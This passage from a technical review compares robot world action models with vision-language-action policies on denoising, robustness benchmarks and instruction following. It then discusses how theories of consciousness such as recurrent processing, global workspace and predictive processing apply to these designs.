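On four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm, the best single setting was to leave the future video as pure noise and run the generator once, which gave an average success rate of 46.9%. Choosing the best stopping point for each task raised the average to 56.3%, which suggests that some tasks benefit from a partly denoised video. This gain is uncertain because the scores are consistent with 24 trials per task, in which case the improvements would be four, one, four and zero extra successes. Picking the best of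 several settings after seeing the results also favours settings that got lucky.

Pai and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that generated videos contain errors. The action module learned from recordings of what actually happened next, so a finished but slightly wrong video can mislead it because the wrong details look real. Noise hides those details, and training with noise teaches the module not to rely on them.

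The other explanation is that the features in the generator's middle layers may contain less information about movement late in denoising, even though the video is clearer by then. Early in denoising, the network has to predict how the scene will change. Near the end, its input is almost the finished video, so it can reach a low training loss by passing that input through nearly unchanged.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the generator real recorded futures with varying amounts of noise and measured how accurately the action module reproduced the recorded actions. The error was lowest when the input was about 60% video and 40% noise, and it rose sharply as the noise approached zero. Generation errors can't explain that rise, because the futures were recorded. They may explain why pure noise worked best when the generator had to produce the future itself.

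The policy also worked on a real two-armed robot when its prediction of the future was left as pure noise. It succeeded in 72% and 93% of trials on two package-handling tasks, compared with 43% and 74% for a diffusion policy with extra wrist cameras.

### Whether the robot needs a future at run time

If a video left at pure noise works best, the robot may not need to model the future at all after training. *Fast-WAM* (2026) takes this position. Its policy learns to predict future frames during training, which shapes the features the action module uses, but at run time the video network processes only the current frame. This is much faster, and the policy performs almost as well as one that generates the video.

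Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, accept those results but argue that the tests were too easy. They trained two world action models with Fast-WAM's architecture and settings, using a video generator with 5 billion parameters and an action module with 1 billion. The two models differed only in how they handled future frames. In one, the action module could read the part of the video network that deals with future frames, and the robot denoised those frames at run time. In the other, the action module couldn't read that part, and the robot left the future frames out at run time.

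On familiar LIBERO tasks, the model with a predicted future at run time succeeded in 97.75% of trials and the model without one in 96.85%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the camera position, the lighting, the background and the arm's starting pose, success fell to 67.7% with the predicted future and 53.8% without it. The gap also widened when the models had only ten demonstrations per task, and it was widest on tasks for which they had seen videos but no recorded actions.

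This last result suggests that videos without actions help the action module only if it can use the video network's forecast. Those videos can train only the video network, which may learn from them what should happen in the new task.

Zhou and colleagues are promoting a competing method, but they kept the comparison close by building on Fast-WAM's recipe. They also note that another recent project, Faster-WAM, stresses the value of having a predicted future at run time when the surroundings change.

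### One pass over pure noise

The robot may need a video prediction at run time, but not a fully denoised one. Zhou and colleagues took the model that normally denoises its video in ten steps and, without retraining it, ran the video network only once, on pure noise. They kept the resulting features fixed while the action module ran all ten of its own steps.

On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the model without a predicted future by between 8 and 90 points, depending on the test. The nine remaining passes added almost nothing, with their best result ranging from 1.6 points below the single pass to 1.8 points above it.

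The researchers then built a policy, Simple-WAM, that always works this way. Because Simple-WAM only uses the video network on pure noise, they trained it on pure noise half the time and on the usual mixture of noise levels the other half. The table compares Simple-WAM with the two original models.

| Test | Future denoised in ten steps | One pass over pure noise (Simple-WAM) | No future at run time |
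|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 79.5% | 53.8% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 97.2% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9% | 73.6% | 5.9% |
| Time to compute a chunk | 286.9 ms | 74.7 ms | 62.0 ms |

Simple-WAM beat the slower model on all four tests and took about a quarter of the time. It lost one comparison on another benchmark, RoboTwin, where it succeeded in 44.5% of trials on new tasks after watching videos, against 47.3%. On a real two-armed robot, all three models did about equally well in familiar conditions. When the lighting, layout or background changed, Simple-WAM succeeded in 69.2% of trials, compared with 25.2% for the model that doesn't predict the future.

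The large gain on LIBERO-Plus fits the first explanation from Pai and colleagues. An unfamiliar scene can introduce errors into the video a model generates, and leaving the future as noise avoids those errors. The 12-point lead over the slower model probably comes partly from the special training, not only from skipping steps.

The two delays nearly match those of the fine and coarse estimates in the earlier moving-cup example, but here the faster option seems to lose no accuracy. However, the tests covered changed scenes and new tasks, not objects that move by themselves. The slower model is also a weak baseline, because DreamZero's developers had already cut its denoising from four steps to one through further training.

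Judging by the timings, most of Simple-WAM's remaining delay comes from refining the actions. Zhou and colleagues report that the slower model runs ten video passes and ten action steps, while Simple-WAM runs one video pass and ten action steps. If nothing else takes time, a video pass takes about 24 milliseconds and an action step about 5, so refining the actions takes about 51 of Simple-WAM's 75 milliseconds. Using two action steps, as the minimal iterative policy does, would reduce the total to about 34 milliseconds, though nobody seems to have tried the combination.

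### Why the noise itself matters

Pure noise contains no information about the scene, so it is odd that it helps. The extra inputs may just give the network more room to compute. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training one version that replaced the noisy future with zeros and another that replaced it with values optimized during training.

| Input in place of the future | Changed surroundings | Ten demonstrations per task | New tasks from video |
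|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.5% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned values | 59.8% | 87.6% | 10.6% |
| Zeros | 65.3% | 89.6% | 9.8% |

Noise prompts the network to start forecasting. Zeros and learned values took up as much space as the noise but did far worse. The researchers attribute this to the generator's original training, in which it learned to turn noise into video and never received zeros or learned values in that position.

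This also fits what flow matching requires of a network. To predict the right velocity from pure noise, the network has to work out the average of the possible futures from the current image and the instruction, just as the policy in the obstacle example starts with the average action. The action module reads the intermediate features of this computation, which could hold a good deal of information about how the scene will change, even though no video has been generated yet.

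The network still has to learn to generate complete videos, even though the robot never finishes one at run time. When Zhou and colleagues trained it only on pure noise, average success across the three kinds of test fell from 94.2% to 88.6%.

Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to a 5-billion-parameter generator that was not pretrained on large robot datasets. A larger model, or one with that pretraining, might gain more from later denoising steps, or might not need a predicted future.

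### When the features are the problem

In *DeVA*, Zhang, Khose and colleagues (2026) found that the later denoising steps can be useful. Their policy also combines a video generator with a separate action module. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the policy succeeded in 49.6% of trials when the action module read the generator's features only at the last denoising step, and in 53.2% when it combined features from several steps.

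They suggest that the last step is too specialised in reconstructing the video, which is close to the second explanation for mimic-video. The lead is small, and they don't report how much it varies between training runs. They also didn't test the first step on its own, so the result isn't evidence against Simple-WAM. This design saves no time, because the robot has to go through all the steps to collect their features.

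In a third version, Zhang and colleagues used the last step and kept the generator's weights frozen, and success dropped to 22.4%. Success depended much more on how well the generator's features suited robot control than on which denoising steps they came from.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, reached a similar conclusion with a humanoid robot. Their policy reads the video generator once, at pure noise, as Simple-WAM does. They found that the model could generate a plausible video of the task and still move the arm wrongly. To find out why, they replaced the generator's features at one location in the scene at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed. In one case, the robot was supposed to pick up a banana, but the location that most affected the predicted action was a person in the background.

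The researchers then trained the generator so that its features also resembled those of DINOv2, an image network whose features group similar parts of a scene together. Success in familiar conditions rose from 34% to 80%, still using a single pass over noise. One pass can be enough, but only if the action module can extract the information required to choose actions from the features. The quality of the predicted video is a poor guide to whether it can.

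### What remains of the coarse percept

These experiments refine actions and predicted futures, but not the percept, the third thing a system might refine. In the policies that Pan and colleagues tested, the observation stays the same through every step. Mimic-video and Simple-WAM add noise only to the future frames, not to the current camera image. The robot has therefore processed a sharp picture of the present before any refinement begins, whereas the walker who jumps at something long and thin reacts before seeing it clearly.

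Simple-WAM works from pure noise rather than a blurred picture of the future, so it has not even a rough outline of the cup to act on. Whatever its features contain about the cup's future position comes from the current image, the instruction and what the network learned in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues were right that LingBot-VA can do without a sharp forecast, if Simple-WAM's results carry over to it. But the results don't show how blurred a forecast can be before the arm misses the rim of a moving cup. The intermediate settings in mimic-video come closer to testing that, and there the best amount of noise varied from task to task.

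A direct test would have to interrupt the processing of the camera image itself and make the arm move using what the network had worked out so far. The nearest existing case is DP-AG, a variant of Diffusion Policy. It uses the policy's noise predictions to adjust the image features during denoising, rather than keeping them fixed, so the representation of the scene changes as the action becomes more definite. For example, once a movement has begun to settle on the handle of a cup, the features could come to emphasise the handle.

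DP-AG refines a percept in the relevant sense, because it keeps revising its representation of its surroundings after the image has arrived. The volunteers' brains likewise kept processing the dots after the dots had gone, but their hands were already moving during that processing. A robot running DP-AG waits until denoising is complete before it moves, so it never acts on a coarse percept.

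## Whether predicting the future makes robots more robust

Simple-WAM's lead over a model without future frames was largest when the surroundings or the task changed, but both models were WAMs. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* makes the bolder claim that WAMs cope with change better than VLAs do. It argues that video models give a robot prior knowledge of physics, so WAMs generalise to unseen environments and adapt to new robots with fewer demonstrations. NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it develops the Cosmos video models and sells the processors that run them. The reasoning is still plausible, because a video generator has learned how scenes change over time, whereas the network inside a VLA has learned mostly from still images and text.

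### Seven changes to familiar tasks

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim by altering the conditions for policies that had already learned a set of simulated tasks. It uses LIBERO-Plus, which has one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark with two arms that was built for the study. The table shows success rates on the two-armed benchmark for two VLAs (π0.5 and X-VLA), a hybrid (MOTUS) and a WAM (LingBot-VA).

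| | π0.5 | X-VLA | MOTUS | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 78.4% | 65.6% | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Camera moved | 45.6% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 28.9% |
| Different starting pose | 27.6% | 65.2% | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| Instruction reworded | 74.4% | 64.4% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Different lighting | 49.6% | 63.1% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| Different background | 71.7% | 58.6% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy images | 64.9% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 80.9% |
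| Extra objects | 56.8% | 34.8% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| Overall under changes | 58.6% | 53.1% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Time to compute a chunk | 63 ms | 195 ms | 1,175 ms | 5,230 ms |

LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 15.6 points under changed conditions, but it already led by 13.7 points under the original ones, so most of its lead comes from being better at the tasks rather than from coping better with change. LingBot-VA, MOTUS and X-VLA each kept 81% or 82% of their original success rate when conditions changed, and π0.5 kept 75%.

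Results also varied widely across the changes included in the average. LingBot-VA performed very well with new lighting and extra objects but badly when the camera was moved, a change that π0.5 handled best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining helps little when the geometry of the scene changes.

On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scored highest at 85.7%, ahead of the WAMs Cosmos Policy (82.2%) and GE-Act (80.3%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied data from robots and the web made up for π0.5's lack of video pretraining.

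They also report that hybrids fall between the two families. MOTUS contains a video generator but produces actions through a separate image-text network. VLA-JEPA, which scored 77.9% on LIBERO-Plus, is a VLA that also learns to predict future states from videos of people. The pattern depends partly on how the models are classified, though, because MOTUS also seems to count as a WAM under Kadam and Parsa's definition.

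LingBot-VA also took more than five seconds per chunk to reach its robustness score of 74.2% on this benchmark, using 25 denoising steps for video and 50 for actions. Its setting for real robots uses three steps for video and five for actions and takes 480 milliseconds, so the score may not apply to the version that controls a real arm. A five-second delay does no harm in a simulation where objects stay put, but it would be too long to react to a person pulling a cup away.

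### What else differs between the families

Other differences between these models could explain the results just as well as the choice between video and image-text pretraining. Two later papers add useful comparisons on LIBERO-Plus. *OpenWAM* (2026) studies how to design and train WAMs, and *Faster-WAM* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a WAM with a very small action module.

| Model | Family | Robot data before the benchmark's own | LIBERO-Plus |
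|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | Several kinds of robot, plus web data | 85.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | None | 82.2% |
| GE-Act | WAM | 3,000 hours | 80.3% |
| Faster-WAM | WAM | None | 78.3% |
| StarVLA | VLA | None | 74.1% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | None | 51.5% |

Differences in robot training data are the most obvious confound. Cosmos Policy came close to π0.5 without any earlier training on robot data, which supports the idea that video can replace some of that data. But LingBot-VA was trained on 16,000 hours of robot data before the benchmark and scored only about 69.5% on LIBERO-Plus in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

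The kind of training data also matters. OpenWAM-α, the OpenWAM project's model, succeeded in 33.8% of trials with a moved camera and 39.8% with noisy images. Its single-arm data came from two sources, one of which used fixed camera positions. ABot-M0.5, a WAM that predicts a similar kind of video but had far more varied single-arm data, scored 70.5% and 75.5%.

The action module can make as much difference as the data. Faster-WAM and Fast-WAM use the same 5-billion-parameter video generator, and neither generates future frames at run time, but Faster-WAM scored 26.8 points higher. For Faster-WAM, Ma and colleagues cut the action module to a single layer, let it read from every layer of the video network, and stopped giving it the instruction and the arm's position directly. They argue that a large action module can overfit to the small number of robot demonstrations.

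This result weakens two explanations for Fast-WAM's poor score. *OpenWAM* compares Fast-WAM with StarVLA, because neither had earlier robot training, and concludes that WAMs fit familiar conditions better while VLAs generalise better. It attributes WAMs' weaker generalisation to errors that build up over many predicted frames. But Fast-WAM predicts no frames at run time, so it can't accumulate errors this way, and Faster-WAM beats StarVLA. Zhou and colleagues attributed a gain of similar size to having a predicted future at run time, but Faster-WAM scored almost the same without one. The problem may instead be a poor connection between Fast-WAM's video network and its actions, which either Faster-WAM's changes or a predicted future can fix.

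Model size is another confound, though perhaps a smaller one. OpenWAM tested WAMs built on four video generators. Success rose with generator size, but a 14-billion-parameter generator beat a 5-billion-parameter one by only 1.4 points. The choice of implementation can matter more. Zhang and colleagues list a published LIBERO-Plus score of 53.6% for π0, but measured 69.4% with a different implementation. That difference is as large as LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 on the two-armed benchmark.

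Ordinary LIBERO no longer distinguishes between good policies. Faster-WAM scores 98.3% and π0.5 scores 96.9%, so a perfect policy would beat π0.5 by only about three points.

A fair comparison would train both families on the same robot recordings, with networks of similar size, the same kind of action module, and equal computation in training and at run time. It would also test them in unfamiliar conditions where neither scores close to 0% or 100%. The original pretraining would still have to differ, because that is the difference being tested. None of these studies meets all the conditions. The comparison of StarVLA with Fast-WAM uses the same robot data for both, but its result depends on the choice of WAM.

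### The same human videos for both families

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data more closely in *EgoStudy*. They trained a VLA and a WAM on egocentric video, which people record from their own viewpoint while using their hands. Both models predicted the same kind of action, a chunk of 32 wrist and fingertip poses that could describe a human hand or a robot's. They kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed, varied the human data from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours, and gave both models the same number of training updates.

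They then trained both models further on simulated kitchen tasks for a humanoid robot and ran 240 trials with each version.

| | 1% of the human video | All of it |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| WAM | 39.6% | 45.4% |

The WAM led by only three or four successes, which could easily be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that VLAs gain more than WAMs from additional human video holds only for the error in predicted wrist movements. On the robot's own tasks, the WAM gained 5.8 points and the VLA 5.5.

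The networks also differed in size, with the VLA starting from an image-text network with 4 billion parameters and the WAM from a video generator with 14 billion. With a different generator of 5 billion parameters, the WAM had trouble using extra human video to improve its predictions of robot movement. The VLA's error fell by a similar amount whether its network had 4 or 8 billion parameters. A WAM may therefore need a larger network to benefit from the same video. In the main comparison, the researchers also sampled movements in the way that suited the WAM, although another method gave the VLA lower errors.

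Yuan and colleagues found a possible reason for the difference. As they added human video, the VLA's internal features for human and robot scenes became more alike, while the WAM's showed no consistent change. They hypothesize that a model has to encode whether a hand is made of skin or metal to generate video, but not to output movements alone. This explanation resembles LeCun's objection to predicting every blade of grass.

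The experiment is a good test of learning from human video. It is a weak test of robustness because the models had already trained on the robot tasks and the researchers didn't deliberately disturb the camera or the lighting.

### Correct forecasts that the arm ignores

A video model can generalise well even when the robot using it does not. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (Mishra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recombining familiar LIBERO tasks. For example, a policy that had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet had to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet.

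On ordinary LIBERO, the existing policies in the table all scored above 96%. The new combinations were much harder.

| Policy | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT | 6.4% |
| Mishra and colleagues' policy | 55.7% |
| The same approach with adaptive guidance | 59.4% |

All these policies except π0.5 use video models, so video pretraining alone doesn't enable a policy to recombine tasks. Mishra and colleagues found two cases in which the action module did not follow the video network's prediction. In a new task, the network predicted the correct task while the arm repeated a movement from training. In a familiar task, the prediction was wrong but the movement was correct.

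To measure how much it relies on the forecast, they use the network's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input:

temporal ratio = attention to future frames / attention to the current frame

If the future frames receive 60% of this attention and the current frame 40%, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio tended to be higher in successful attempts. It also rose while the robot was selecting an object or destination and fell during grasping, when the exact current position matters more.

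Adaptive guidance uses these changes. At each denoising step, the system calculates the action velocity v three times: normally, without the instruction, and with a longer forecast. It then exaggerates the differences:

v_guided = v + w₁(v − v_without instruction) + w₂(v_longer forecast − v)

The weights w₁ and w₂ grow, up to a limit, as the temporal ratio rises above its value at the start of the task. They are zero when the ratio is below that value, so the guidance doesn't disturb a precise grasp.

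The guidance added only 3.7 points, so most of the improvement over earlier policies came from the underlying design. Mishra and colleagues got their best results from partly denoised video, and found that the action module relied on the current frame instead when the video was nearly pure noise. Simple-WAM works from pure noise, but its developers trained it specially for that. The 55.7% is also the best result from a search over many settings, so it probably overstates the policy's performance somewhat. The new policy is also weaker on LIBERO's ordinary long tasks, where it scored 82.6% with guidance, compared with 97.6% for Cosmos Policy.

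### Instructions that the robot represents but does not follow

Instructions can similarly fail to control the arm. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) left a familiar scene unchanged and asked the robot for a different object that was visible and within reach. The table shows which object each policy went for in simulation.

| Policy | Family | Usual object | Requested object |
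|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 96.5% | 1.3% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 96.3% | 1.8% |

The two VLAs did much the same on real robots, where the researchers didn't test the WAMs. The policies had information about the right object but rarely used it to choose where to reach. Simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity, and changing the instruction also changed the intermediate action predictions.

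The training data probably explain much of this. In these scenes, the demonstrations always used the same target, so a policy could learn the task from the picture alone. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, Fast-WAM still completed 87% of the usual tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share one scene, the same change cut success to between 4% and 12% for all four policies, which suggests they can depend on language when the scene doesn't reveal the task.

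Predicting the future doesn't solve this problem. LingBot-VA generates a forecast at run time but still went for the usual object almost every time. Its forecast might also show the usual object, or it might show the right one but not affect the arm's movement, as in Mishra and colleagues' example. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that WAMs often make more progress towards the target and disturb other objects less than VLAs do. Both findings can be true because a robot that always heads for the usual object looks purposeful when the instruction names that object.

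### Equal budgets and faster policies

If a WAM takes more computation to train, a VLA given the same amount could train for longer. EgoStudy matched the number of updates, but a 14-billion-parameter network needs roughly three and a half times as much computation per update as a 4-billion-parameter one, if computation grows in proportion to size. The WAM therefore used more computation to reach nearly the same success rate. For their real-robot tests, Mishra and colleagues matched the computing budgets of π0, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, at the equivalent of a million training steps on 32 Nvidia H200 processors. This equalises the computation used to adapt the models to the robot, but not the computation used to pretrain them.

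WAMs no longer have to be slower at run time. On the same consumer graphics card, Faster-WAM computed a chunk in 52 milliseconds and π0.5 in 67.7. Faster-WAM scored 7.4 points lower than π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, but it had not been pretrained on robot data. It scored 4.2 points higher than StarVLA, which had no such pretraining either. This is some evidence that video pretraining helps when robot data is scarce, even if the model spends little extra time computing each chunk.

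Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology developed W2A, which learns from a video generator but runs without it. Before training the policy, they compress the generator's features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The compressed features may still be useful for control even though they have lost much of their visual detail.

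On CALVIN, W2A was trained in three simulated environments and tested in a fourth, where it completed an average of 4.30 tasks out of five, compared with 4.33 for VPP, which still uses a video model at run time. On a real arm, W2A folded a towel in 76.7% of trials and inserted a USB plug in 50%, while OpenVLA managed 50% and 20%. OpenVLA is much older and weaker than π0.5, so the real-robot results don't show that W2A beats a good VLA. The CALVIN result is more relevant to robustness, but it covers only one new environment. A distilled policy might still fail when someone moves the camera, as many of the larger models do.

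## What the architecture bears on consciousness

No study seems to have compared autoregressive and diffusion models for consciousness, as researchers have compared VLAs and WAMs for robustness. The best available approach is to apply existing theories of consciousness to these designs, but most of those theories are about brains, so applying them to a robot policy takes some guesswork.

"Consciousness" can mean two things. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995 because he worried that researchers who relied on people's reports were measuring access when they claimed to measure experience. The design of a robot policy affects what information it can use. Whether the design could affect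 experience depends on the theory of consciousness.

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicator properties, which are features that count as evidence of consciousness under some theory. They revised their approach in a 2025 paper. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, they consider only computational theories, on which consciousness depends on how a system processes information. They concluded that no current AI system was conscious, but that there was no obvious barrier to building a system with the indicator properties. They first reached that conclusion before π0, V-JEPA 2 or DreamZero existed.

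### Where each design has feedback

Recurrence is processing in which later results feed back into the process that produced them. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, recurrence makes perception conscious. Signals first travel from the eyes through the brain's visual areas without producing any experience. Experience begins when higher areas send their results back to lower ones. For example, colour helps the brain guess what an object is, and the guess then helps it correct its estimate of the colour.

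Most VLAs and WAMs use transformers, a type of network that has no recurrence within a single run. Information moves from each layer to the next and never returns to an earlier one.

Generating tokens adds a loop, because each sampled token becomes input for the next run. The system also stores intermediate results from every layer, which later runs can read. But the stored output of layer 20 can only affect layer 21 and above. Only the sampled token travels from the top of the network back to the bottom, and it carries little information. A token chosen from 256 movement bins carries at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

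Denoising feeds back much more. A chunk of 16 actions with seven values each contains 112 numbers, and all of them return to the network at every denoising step. But the action module normally keeps only this estimate of the actions and discards its intermediate results.

The bigger problem for a diffusion policy is that its loop revises a movement, while recurrent processing theory is about perception. The theory's indicator property in the 2023 list is recurrence in the parts of a system that process sensory input. Diffusion Policy keeps its image features fixed while it denoises the actions, so its loop is outside those parts. DP-AG comes closer to what the theory requires because it adjusts its image features while it generates the action.

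A WAM that denoises future frames is harder to classify. It repeatedly revises a prediction that resembles a percept, while the current camera frame stays fixed. Even if this revision did matter for consciousness, engineers could remove it with little or no loss of performance, as Simple-WAM's developers did.

Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC uses two kinds of feedback. The model can reuse its own predictions as inputs, and the search builds on its best candidate plans. Neither loop changes the features of the current image. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the game-playing program AlphaGo, whose search through possible moves has a little recurrence but perhaps not enough to qualify.

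Recurrent processing theory concerns feedback loops inside the perceptual system. It doesn't concern feedback through the world, which any closed-loop robot has, whatever its design, because each movement changes the next image. Feedback alone can't be enough for consciousness, since a microphone too close to its loudspeaker also has feedback and produces only a shriek. Supporters of these theories usually add that the signals must form rich, structured representations. Astral Codex Ten calls this a cop-out, because a shriek seems rich enough for people to experience when they hear it.

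### Evidence of a workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, requires a different kind of feedback. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, where they did the research. They began by finding the internal states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

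J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the network's internal state at that layer and h_final is its state at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first state shifts the second. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates a general readiness to say a word from the effects of one particular prompt. Multiplying an internal state by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the model is ready to say. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that corresponds to such words the J-space.

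The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but Claude appears to reason with it. While Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared there in turn. When Claude was asked a question about legs, replacing "ant" with "spider" in the J-space changed its answer from 6 to 8. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage made it say that the passage was in French, but it kept writing in Spanish. The J-space therefore seems to affect deliberate answers but not routine processing, much like conscious thought in people.

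Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of the theory, suggested further tests. In one, Claude read a passage that implied a country by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the country from the early layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name it when asked to. But when Claude had to name a different country, it wrongly named the implied one about five times as often. People similarly seem to need conscious control to hold back an obvious response.

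In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery a landmark but also describe differences from the human workspace.

| In humans | In Claude |
|---|---|
| Information enters suddenly or not at all | Later layers quickly settle on one reading of an ambiguous input, but a full test would use inputs of gradually increasing strength |
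| Working memory holds three or four items | The J-space holds about 25 words, which may amount to only six or so separate ideas |
| The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections | The J-space shares ordinary units with the rest of the processing |
| Loops between brain areas sustain activity without outside input | Each run goes one way, from the first layer to the last |
| The workspace belongs to a creature with a body and lasting memories of events | Claude has no body, and a conversation does not change its weights |

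Dehaene and Naccache think the model's layers and its reuse of its own output may partly make up for the missing loops. The layers compute in sequence, so depth in the network could substitute for time in the brain. Each new step of generation also uses its earlier output as input, which links the model's present state to earlier ones. Controlling a robot would give such a model a location in space, but probably not the signals of pleasure and pain that they also mention.

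Butlin, Long and two other researchers wrote a more cautious response, which appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They break global workspace theory into four conditions:

- specialised modules work in parallel;
- a workspace with limited capacity creates a bottleneck between them;
- the workspace broadcasts its contents to every module;
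- what enters the workspace depends on what is already there.

Gurnee and colleagues find strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single connected stream, because different representations might become accessible through unrelated mechanisms. Their method also selects for states that affect many later words, which makes it less surprising that these states are influential. The evidence for separate modules is weaker still, and they don't claim to have found any.

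Anthropic studied its own model and invited the commentaries, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

None of these experiments involved a robot policy. Many VLAs start from a language model and could have inherited a workspace from it, but training on robot data may have changed it. The method for finding the J-space also looks for words, so it may not work on a diffusion module, which outputs movements. In many VLAs, the action module reads from the main network but sends nothing back, so information is not broadcast in both directions. DreamZero is closer to the theory in this respect because its predicted frames and actions influence each other during denoising. But nobody has shown that DreamZero has a bottleneck, which a workspace also requires.

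Even a complete workspace might only provide access consciousness. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company in which ten employees email reports to their boss, who makes decisions and emails instructions back. The company seems to satisfy global workspace theory, but few people would say that it has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, however, hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences, though they think the results make it modestly more likely.

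### Prediction and having a body

The claim that a model perceives by predicting can also mean several things. In predictive processing theories, perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and the brain revises the guess when the signals don't match it. To have the corresponding indicator property, a system must use this process in the parts that handle sensory input.

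All the models considered here learn by making predictions, but that isn't the same as using prediction errors to perceive. When LingBot-VA replaces its predicted frames with real ones, for example, it doesn't compute the mismatch between them and use it to correct its representation of the present. The encoder in V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting missing parts of videos, but at run time it processes each image without first predicting what the image will show.

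The indicator property for embodiment requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception or control. V-JEPA 2-AC meets this requirement most clearly, because it predicts how possible movements would change the robot's view and uses those predictions to choose among them. RT-2 moves a real arm without making such predictions. Diffusion Policy is in between, since predicting a sequence of actions requires some implicit knowledge of what each action does. A model that plans like V-JEPA 2-AC would best meet the indicator whether or not it used diffusion.

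*Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)* (Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, 2026) goes further and makes an embodied world model the basis of experience. On this theory, phenomenal consciousness is what it feels like to be a working model that generates the likely sensory states of an agent with a body. The model has to be coherent in space, time and cause. It produces perception when sensory data constrain it and imagination when they don't. A workspace without such a model could process information without any experience.

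The theory also requires the model to produce its estimates quickly enough to guide the agent's actions, and those actions have to affect the next estimates. V-JEPA 2-AC's search takes 16 seconds, so it meets this condition only in an environment that changes very slowly. DreamZero does much better because it takes in new images several times a second. Of the theories considered so far, this one gives the feedback loop around the generator the largest role.

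Still, DreamZero lacks other features that Safron and colleagues describe. They suggest the brain combines sight, touch, sound and signals from inside the body into one field of experience, centred on the agent. DreamZero has cameras and readings of the arm's position, but no sense of an internal condition that it has to maintain. The theory allows for a virtual body, and Dreamer 4 might have one. But items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, so Dreamer 4's model of cause and effect isn't fully coherent.

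Diffusion also differs from the proposed brain process in its result. Safron and colleagues think that experience is the brain's repeatedly updated estimate of the most probable state of the body and world. Denoising repeatedly updates an estimate too, but it ends with a random sample, which may not be the most probable outcome. If a cup has a 52.5% chance of moving right and a 47.5% chance of moving left, the most probable future has it moving right, but an ideal diffusion model would show it moving left in 47.5% of its samples.

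### Perception that has not led to action

In *Consciousness as the dissipation of information*, Schetselaar reverses the usual connection between consciousness and control by proposing that consciousness is perception that the perceiver can't act on, or hasn't yet turned into action. A walker who immediately jumps at the sight of something long and thin turns most of the available information into movement, while one who stands wondering whether it is a snake leaves more of it unused. On this proposal, the experience is that unused information.

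He starts by observing that experiences seem private and impossible to put fully into words. He attributes this to people being unable to divide an experience into the concepts they would need to communicate it. All communication involves action, and any action can communicate something, so he concludes that a state that can't lead to communication can't lead to action either.

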